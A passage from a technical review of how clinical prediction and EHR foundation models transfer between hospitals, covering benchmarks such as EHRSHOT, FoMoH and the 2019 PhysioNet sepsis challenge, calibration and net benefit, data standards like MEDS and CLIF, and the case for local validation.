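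EHR-FM's main version was pretrained on more than three million patients from Taiwan's national health insurance and two million from several US states, so its test results do not measure transfer from Taiwanese data alone. Over 20% of the medical codes did not match at first. Sun and colleagues aligned the codes, then tested the model on EHRSHOT's six tasks of predicting a new diagnosis, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer. They compared it with CLMBR, a model of similar size pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. The smallest EHR-FM had a higher AUROC than CLMBR at nearly every number of training examples, and a version with 2.4 billion parameters did better still.

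This is good evidence that pretraining can transfer between health systems once the codes match. It covers only six of the 15 tasks, though, and AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. A classifier trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases will greatly overestimate the risk of a rare disease unless the developer recalibrates it.

A smaller experiment separates the contributions of the two countries. Sun and colleagues pretrained the same network on different data, trained it further on labelled US patients and predicted 11 chronic diseases in other US patients:

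| Pretraining data | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4 |
| Taiwan, 6 billion tokens | 89.8 |
| US, 100 million tokens repeated 60 times | 91.0 |
| Half US (repeated 30 times), half Taiwan | 91.2 |

Pretraining on Taiwanese records helped, but pretraining on one-sixtieth as much American data helped more. Adding the Taiwanese data to the American data raised the average by only 0.2 points.

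### From Stanford to Columbia

Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, tested a transfer in which the model did worse. FoMoH is a benchmark of 14 tasks built on the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Most of its models were pretrained there, but one, a Mamba network (an architecture for long sequences), was pretrained at Stanford. Pang and colleagues compared it with the same architecture pretrained at Columbia, freezing both networks and fitting only a logistic regression on labelled Columbia patients. The table gives average ranks by AUROC among eight models, where 1 is best.

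| Model | 100 labelled patients | All available labels (up to 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, pretrained at Columbia | 5.14 | 3.79 |
| Mamba, pretrained at Stanford | 6.07 | 7.64 |
| Best conventional model | 4.64 | 3.43 |

The Stanford network ranked close to last when labels were plentiful. On some tasks, it did worse than conventional models with no pretraining. The ranks don't show how large the differences were, but the comparison is fairly well controlled because the architecture was the same. Pang and colleagues attribute the result to differences in patients and diseases, and to Columbia codes that the network did not recognise. They could not test a second Stanford model, MOTOR, because they lacked information on the units of its laboratory data.

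The contrast with EHR-FM suggests that matching the codes matters a great deal, but doesn't prove it, since EHR-FM also had more varied pretraining data and a different architecture.

### New hospitals and retrained models

Other studies use several databases without moving a trained model between them. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, propose a way of sampling records so that patients with long histories don't dominate pretraining. They report that the gains generalise to eICU and to INSPIRE, a database of surgical patients in Seoul, but they trained a new model from scratch, with a new vocabulary, on each dataset. The results show that the sampling method is useful in several places, but not how a model trained in Boston would perform in Seoul.

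Both kinds of test appear in Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-R1*, which introduces a language model for patient records and a benchmark of 42 tasks called EHR-Bench. The benchmark and the model's training data both come from MIMIC-IV. On its 18 risk-prediction tasks, the model had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.825 for the best general-purpose model. Part of that lead may come from familiarity with one hospital's records. Liao and colleagues therefore also used EHRSHOT, where the model's AUROC was 10% higher than the baselines' without any labelled Stanford patients. That is a real test of domain generalisation. (The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so neither lead applies to current ones.)

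| Test | Records used to train the main model | Test records | Is the hospital new to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, EHRSHOT | Taiwan and several US states | Stanford | Yes, apart from a few labelled patients |
| Liao and colleagues, EHRSHOT | MIMIC-IV | Stanford | Yes |
| Pang and colleagues, Stanford network | Stanford | Columbia | Only in pretraining |
| Pang and colleagues, other models | Columbia | Columbia | No |
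| Liao and colleagues, EHR-Bench | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV | No |
| Placidi and colleagues | Each database separately | The same database | No |

Researchers still commonly evaluate models at a single hospital. *NEST* (2026), for example, compares its model with five earlier ones on MIMIC-IV tasks such as death and readmission. The earlier models' AUROCs ranged from 89.0% to 93.8% for death, but only from 68.8% to 71.0% for readmission. Such results can show which architecture suits one hospital's records.

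EHRSHOT comes closest to a shared test at a new institution, but all its data come from Stanford. For models pretrained at Stanford, such as CLMBR, the institution isn't new, so the same leaderboard can mix them with models pretrained elsewhere. None of these benchmarks uses some hospitals for training and several others for validation and testing, as WILDS does with its tissue slides.

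## What a standard benchmark for medicine would need

No existing test on hospital data has all the features that a standard benchmark needs, though each has some. The table specifies a benchmark for models that predict patient outcomes in intensive care, where most of the public data come from. The numbers in it are judgements.

| Requirement | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten test hospitals with 200 or more events each | With fewer events, chance looks like a difference between hospitals | Excludes most small hospitals |
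| Whole health systems held out, some for validation and others for testing | Methods can rank differently at two new hospitals | Less training data |
| A reference model trained on data from the test hospitals | Separates the effect of the move from the effect of harder patients | Test hospitals must also supply training patients |
| Mortality, plus tasks that depend on local practice | Predictions of death changed little between eICU regions | The meaning of the label may differ too |
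| Public code for labels and harmonisation | Small choices change who counts as a case | Clinicians' and programmers' time |
| Separate tracks for no local data, unlabelled local data and a fixed number of local labels | Local data make the task easier | More runs, and fewer patients left for testing |
| Calibration, net benefit and worst-hospital results as well as AUROC | AUROC doesn't reveal wrong probabilities or count false alarms | Somebody has to choose alarm thresholds |
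| Secret outcomes at the test hospitals | Prevents tuning to the test | The organisers must run other people's models |

### Hospitals and events

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. If a model's true AUROC is 0.80 and 11% of patients die, the standard error of its estimated AUROC is about 0.027 with 100 deaths and 0.019 with 200. For a benchmark, 200 is the better minimum because training methods often differ by only a point or two.

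Few hospitals in the public databases would qualify, since even the largest in the eICU mortality task have only about 130 deaths. Organisers would have to loosen the entry criteria, add more years of data or recruit other hospitals.

The number of test hospitals matters as well as their size. Suppose a method's advantage over ERM varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of two points. Its average advantage then has a standard error of about 1.2 points with three test hospitals and 0.6 with ten, however many patients each has.

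Hospitals in the same health system often share software and policies, so organisers should hold out whole systems for testing. Distance may matter too. Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*, trained a mortality model at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and tested it on 94,356 admissions at eight US health systems. The AUROC was 0.81 on Rush patients from other years, and 0.83 and 0.81 at two other systems in the Chicago area. The lowest AUROC was 0.74, at Emory in Atlanta and the University of Minnesota. This could be a coincidence, but a benchmark whose test hospitals are all near its training hospitals might make models look more robust than they are.

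The benchmark should also reserve several hospitals for validation. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, the specialised methods did better than ERM at the single validation hospital but did worse than it at the test hospital. Validation hospitals contribute nothing to training, which is easier to accept with 50 hospitals than with five.

### Reference models and tasks

A model can do worse at a new hospital just because the patients there are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues describe an evaluation of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on new data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble each other. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median on the new data to 0.68, so those differences account for a third of the drop.

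A medical benchmark would also need a reference model trained on data from the test hospitals, as in WILDS. The fairest version trains on the same number of patients as the ordinary model but includes some from the test hospitals. If the outcomes for test-hospital patients are secret, the organisers have to train the reference model themselves.

Organisers should keep tasks where models turn out to perform just as well in the new domain, although WILDS, Wild-Time and TableShift all leave them out. A hospital can't know in advance whether a shift will harm its model, so it needs to know whether a method makes the model worse when there is no shift. An unselected set of tasks would also give the first fair estimate of how often moving a model to a new hospital lowers its performance.

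To test whether a method removes shortcuts, a benchmark also needs hospitals where a shortcut reverses or becomes much weaker. Doctors' habits in ordering tests, such as when they order a lactate test, are a likely source of shortcuts. Organisers could publish how often each hospital takes each measurement and include some hospitals with unusual habits in the test set.

The tasks should include predicting death in hospital, for comparison with earlier work, as well as readmission and length of stay, which depend more on local practice. But a longer stay may reflect a shortage of nursing home places rather than the patient's condition, and no training method can predict that without local information. Predicting a laboratory value, such as creatinine, some hours ahead is a useful third kind of task because it needs no clinical definition.

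Recognising patients for whom a model is unsuitable is a separate task and deserves its own test. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, suggest building such tests from patients excluded from a study or patients with a disease withheld from training. In their example, the best detector separated Covid-19 patients from earlier intensive care patients in Amsterdam with an AUROC above 0.90. A good detector can warn a hospital not to use a model, but it doesn't improve the model's predictions.

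### Code for labels and harmonisation

A written description of a dataset is often too vague for another team to rebuild it. McDermott (2026), in *MEDS & OHDSI*, cites a 2017 attempt by Alistair Johnson and others to reconstruct the datasets of 28 published studies that used MIMIC. In half of the 38 experiments, their patient count differed from the published one by at least 25%.

Labels for events that come and go are especially easy to define in different ways. Londschien and colleagues predict circulatory failure within the next eight hours, which they define as low blood pressure (or treatment for it) together with a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. Suppose an invented patient is stable until hour 5, has circulatory failure from hour 5 to hour 7 and then recovers:

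| Hour of prediction | Label under their rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Failure begins within eight hours |
| 6 | None | The patient already has circulatory failure |
| 9 | Negative, if tests confirm that the patient stays stable | No new failure within eight hours |

Another team might count hour 6 as positive, since the failure continues into hour 7. That would make the task easier, because a patient in circulatory failure now is likely to still be in it an hour later. Two teams could then publish very different scores for the same model on the same patients. A benchmark should therefore include a versioned program that creates its labels, and require everyone to use it.

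### Three tracks for local data

The main track would allow no data from the test hospitals. This matches how a hospital buys a finished model and uses it without adapting it.

A second track would allow records without outcomes. It is probably the least important of the three for patient records, because hospitals usually know which of their past intensive care patients died, though they may not know which of their old tissue slides contain tumour. Unlabelled records are more realistic when an expert must read the chart to assign the label, or when the outcome takes a year to become known.

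The third track would allow a fixed number of labelled local patients, for example 100 or 1,000. Many hospitals are in this position, and these sample sizes fall within the range where Londschien and colleagues found that refitting an external model usually works best. The organisers should select consecutive patients so that the sample reflects how common the outcome is. EHRSHOT's samples don't reflect this because it fixes the number of cases.

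A sample of 100 patients may contain only ten deaths, so results will vary a lot between samples. The organisers should draw several samples and report the spread of results. Ideally, the local patients would also come from earlier years than the test patients, as they would in practice.

### Why AUROC is not enough

Suppose a sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 0.9, so it stays silent for 90% of patients without it. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at two hospitals.

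| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 3% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 30 |
| True alarms | 80 | 24 |
| False alarms | 90 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 20% |

If sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals at every threshold, the AUROC is also the same, even though four out of five alarms at the second hospital are false.

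Whether such an alarm is worth having depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit, a common measure of clinical usefulness, takes this into account. With TP true alarms and FP false alarms among n patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the lowest risk at which a doctor would want to act. A doctor who acts at 20% accepts four false alarms for each true one, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one. At the first hospital, the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.090/4, or about 0.058. At the second, it is 0.024 − 0.097/4, which is almost zero, so the alarm is no more useful there than no alarm. If somebody notices the problem, the second hospital could fix it by recalibrating the model and choosing a higher threshold.

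AUROC can also stay level while a model's predicted probabilities become badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, applied to 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average predicted risk was 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

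A benchmark should report the ratio of observed to expected events and the calibration slope for every hospital. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome (lower is better), is a poor substitute because it also depends on the death rate. If a model gives every patient the hospital's average risk p, its Brier score is p(1 − p). That is 0.069 at a hospital where 7.4% die and 0.113 where 13% die, the lowest and highest rates among the eight systems that Rojas and colleagues studied.

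The results show that comparing hospitals by Brier score can be misleading. Oregon Health & Science University had the best score, 0.059, although the model overestimated deaths there. At a risk threshold of 30%, the net benefit in Oregon was only 0.006, equivalent to finding six patients per 1,000 who would die, with no false alarms. The net benefit was 0.025 at the University of Chicago, which tied for the worst Brier score.

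The result at the worst hospital matters because an average can hide a failure. But it should be interpreted carefully, because one hospital would score lowest by chance even if the model worked equally well at all of them. If the true AUROC were 0.80 at each of ten hospitals, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.019, the lowest measured value would be about 0.77 on average.

A prediction interval is a useful addition because it estimates the range of results that a new hospital should expect. Van Calster and colleagues report one for a model that predicts deaths from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the number of deaths at a new hospital could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the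 number predicted.

### PhysioNet's hidden hospital

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge is the best demonstration so far of testing models on a hidden hospital and scoring them by clinical usefulness. The organisers published the records of 40,336 intensive care patients from two US hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess (A) and Emory (B) (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019, *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*). They kept back the records of another 24,819 patients, some from A and B and the rest from a third system (C) that they did not name. All the labels followed the Sepsis-3 definition.

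The records had 40 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results in hourly steps. The organisers merged codes for the same measurement but deliberately kept gaps and errors in the data. For every hour of a stay, the submitted program had to decide whether to raise an alarm, using only the data up to that point.

The utility score rewarded alarms from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to three hours after it, with the highest reward at six hours before. It penalised missed cases increasingly as time passed, and gave a small penalty for each hour of false alarm. The organisers then rescaled the total:

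$$\text{score}=\frac{U-U_{\text{no alarms}}}{U_{\text{best possible}}-U_{\text{no alarms}}}$$

A perfect program scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. A negative score means the hospital would be better off without the program, at least by the organisers' weighting of benefits and harms.

Of the 104 teams that took part, 88 submitted at least one program that the organisers could score. These are the five prize-eligible entries with the highest overall scores, and an unofficial entry that did slightly better:

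| Entry | System A | System B | System C (hidden) | All test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.360 |
| Second | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.345 |
| Third | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.339 |
| Fourth | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.337 |
| Fifth | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.337 |
| Unofficial | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.364 |

All six did worse at the hidden system, C, than a program that never raises an alarm. This is hard to see in the overall score because a back-calculation from the table suggests that system C contributed only about 13% of the weight, so a team could win while failing there.

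Programs that ranked high by AUROC at system A also ranked high at C, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For the utility score, the correlation between A and C was −0.03, so a program's score at A did not help predict its score at C. At C, the correlation between AUROC and the utility score was only 0.05.

Alarm thresholds that did not suit system C would explain this pattern, because the utility score depends heavily on the threshold and AUROC doesn't depend on it at all. Sepsis was already less common at B (5.7% of patients) than at A (8.8%), and if it was rarer still at C, the same threshold would have produced more false alarms for each true one. Reyna and colleagues also point out that programs that had learned one hospital's data collection habits tended to do badly at C.

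The challenge had no reference model trained on system C, so we can't tell how high a score was achievable there. Because C was the only hidden system, we also can't tell whether it was unusual. A short recalibration on a few hundred local patients might have turned the negative scores positive, and a track with local labels would test this.

The organisers had to enforce this secrecy. Each team could submit up to ten scored entries in the official phase, but saw results only for system A. The organisers ran one final program per team on the full test set. Several supposedly separate teams got identical scores, and the organisers traced links between them through email addresses and code repositories. PhysioNet lists five teams as disqualified for submitting code substantially similar to another team's.

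### Four ways to provide access

| Route | Example | What researchers can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | WILDS | Everything, including test outcomes | Hospitals rarely allow it for detailed records |
| Download after approval | MIMIC-IV, eICU | Everything, including test outcomes | Slow, and awkward for models that run on a company's servers |
| Sending models to the data | MedPerf, the 2019 challenge | Training data and scores | Hard to find out why a model failed |
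| Synthetic records | Synthetic Hospital | Everything except some test labels | No real hospitals to compare |

Open test data are a growing problem because the training data of large pretrained models may already include them. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, checked 56 medical benchmarks for language models against 46 criteria and found that 49 of the benchmarks had no safeguards against such contamination.

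MedPerf is a platform that sends models to hospitals for testing. Each hospital prepares its data in an agreed form, runs the models on its own computers and returns only the scores. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a brain tumour challenge used the platform to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The other early trials involved scans and surgery, so the logistics have worked in practice but are not yet proven for patient records. Records are harder to prepare than scans, and every participating hospital would have to prepare its own.

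Sending models to the data also makes the reference model and the track with local labels harder to provide, because both require training inside the test hospitals. According to Karargyris and colleagues, scores reveal far less about patients than the weight updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together. A hospital could avoid exchanging updates by training the model alone and returning only its scores, but it would need more computing power and technical staff. Instead of sending models to hospitals, one trusted organiser could hold all the secret records, as in the 2019 challenge. This is easier to run, but each hospital has to agree to hand over its data.

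Synthetic records avoid the privacy problem. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) created 1,268 patients with 5,602 visits from public medical exam questions and similar teaching material. A program linked questions that could concern the same person, and a language model then wrote the connecting history. The exam question fixes the diagnosis in advance, so the correct answer is known even if the chart is incomplete. Doctors who tried to tell the synthetic charts from real ones were right only 53% of the time.

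Synthetic Hospital is useful for testing whether language models can read a long chart. The best of ten models scored 0.73 out of 1 at listing a patient's diagnoses, about the same as the average doctor but well below the best doctor's 0.89. It also has a secret test set of 268 patients, whose labels researchers can use only through a scoring program. About 46% of the diagnoses in that set don't appear among the training patients, so it tests whether models generalise to new diseases.

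Park and colleagues' dataset can't test generalisation to new hospitals, because it is split by patient and all the records come from the same process. They also did not try to match the prevalence of diseases in a real population, so calibration on these patients would mean little. Generating several synthetic hospitals with different testing habits would show how methods respond to a known shift, as Colored MNIST does, but not whether real hospitals differ in that way.

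The most practical arrangement is probably for researchers to train models on the databases that PhysioNet already offers to approved users, then submit the models for testing at hospitals that do not release their records.

### What MEDS and CLIF can contribute

Either arrangement needs a common format, and two recent projects offer different parts of one. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) turns every record into a chronological list of events. It has only three required fields (essentially the patient, the time and a code), according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*. OMOP, an older standard for observational research, has about 400 fields in 40 tables.

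This simplicity has helped MEDS spread. Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework* reports that 27 papers and 17 datasets or dataset formats use it. McDermott lists ready-made converters for six of the ten public intensive care databases, including eICU, MIMIC-IV and HiRID.

MEDS does not match variables between hospitals, because it doesn't restrict which codes they use. If one hospital stores creatinine as CREAT and another as 3071, both records can be valid MEDS files, but a trained model will fail to connect the two codes. The designers chose this deliberately because they expect each hospital to train its own model. The same training program has to run at every hospital, but the trained model doesn't have to work at other hospitals.

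MEDS-DEV, a benchmark project built on the format, follows the same idea. Researchers share task definitions and training programs, then train and test a model on each dataset separately. McDermott wants the tasks to be "conceptually identical" across datasets and the models to be trained from scratch. The results should show which kind of model suits which kind of hospital. That is useful, but it doesn't measure how well a model works at a hospital it has never seen. MEDS-DEV could still supply the task definitions and software for a benchmark that measures this.

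CLIF does more of the matching, though only for intensive care. It has 23 tables covering data such as vital signs, breathing support and drugs given continuously, with a fixed list of permitted values for the main variables. It also keeps each hospital's original labels so that researchers can check the mapping later. For example, one hospital's "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED" becomes "Hemoglobin" in one column and stays unchanged in another.

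This approach requires a lot of work at every hospital. Rojas and colleagues report that each site needed substantial expertise in both data science and intensive care. That work allowed the same program to select the patients and evaluate the Rush model at every site, without any patient data leaving a site.

The CLIF hospitals also come close to the size a benchmark needs. The 33 hospitals had 8,920 deaths in two years, an average of 270 each, although the smaller ones must have had far fewer. All 33 are in the United States, so a benchmark would have to add hospitals from other countries. A reasonable design would store the events in MEDS and use CLIF's definitions to decide what the codes mean.

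### The case for local validation instead

Some researchers think searching for models that work everywhere is a mistake. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a prediction model is never truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. In one study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. In another study, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Even good results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result at the next one.

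Joseph Futoma and colleagues made a similar case in a 2020 article on what they called the myth of generalisability. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further and propose replacing external validation, which tests a model on patients from elsewhere, with repeated validation at each hospital that uses the model. Their journal article, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), points out that researchers rarely study models after deployment, so external validation becomes the final test by default.

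Some evidence from intensive care also favours local models. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on local data often outperformed complex models trained elsewhere. But at hospital 73 in eICU, a simple model trained on data from other hospitals beat one trained on 2,400 local patients. Whether local training works better seems to depend on the task, the type of model and the amount of local data, so a benchmark should include simple models such as logistic regression in every track.

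The critics are right that a hospital should test a model locally before switching it on. A retrospective benchmark can't replace that test, and it can't show what happens once staff act on the predictions. If a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients earlier and fewer of them die as a result, its original predictions will overstate their risk of death.

Local testing does not replace a benchmark for comparing methods. A hospital can use a local test to check whether its model is good enough, but a developer needs data from many hospitals to learn which of 20 training methods is most likely to produce a good model in general, or how many local patients are enough for recalibration.

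Small hospitals also can't easily test models using only their own patients. An intensive care unit with 300 patients a year and a death rate of 10% would need more than three years to record 100 deaths and almost seven to record 200. By then the treatments and patients may have changed. Such a hospital has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere, even if it monitors its own results.

A benchmark built from the public intensive care databases would offer the weakest evidence to hospitals in regions with little data, such as Africa and Latin America, which those databases don't cover. Mitchell, Dee and Celi warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving such regions out of medical datasets may perpetuate global inequality in health.

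Companies may still advertise a high rank as proof that a product is safe. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that people may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use. A benchmark could reduce this risk by publishing the prediction interval and the worst hospital's result next to every average, and by stating that a score is not approval to use a model.

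### How existing candidates compare

No existing candidate fully meets more than three of the six requirements in the table below. Rockenschaub and colleagues' comparison of four databases has a good basic design but no secret outcomes. The CLIF study and the 2019 challenge had secret records and useful metrics, but no reference model. Combining the public databases with secret records from CLIF hospitals would therefore fill several gaps.

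The table leaves out Wild-Time and TableShift, which don't hold out hospitals in their clinical tasks. It also omits YAIB and MEDS-DEV, which are software frameworks without an official split between training and test hospitals.

| Candidate | New hospitals for testing | Reference model | Tasks that depend on practice | Tracks for local data | Calibration or benefit among the main metrics | Secret outcomes |
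|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet challenge, 2019 | Partly (one system) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CLIF mortality study | Yes (seven systems) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues, four databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Londschien and colleagues, nine databases | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly (labelled data only) | Partly | No |
| BEDS-Bench | Partly (children only) | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
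| Zhang and colleagues, eICU regions | Partly (one region) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EHRSHOT | Partly (Stanford only) | Partly | Yes | Partly (labelled data only) | No | No |
| Synthetic Hospital | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
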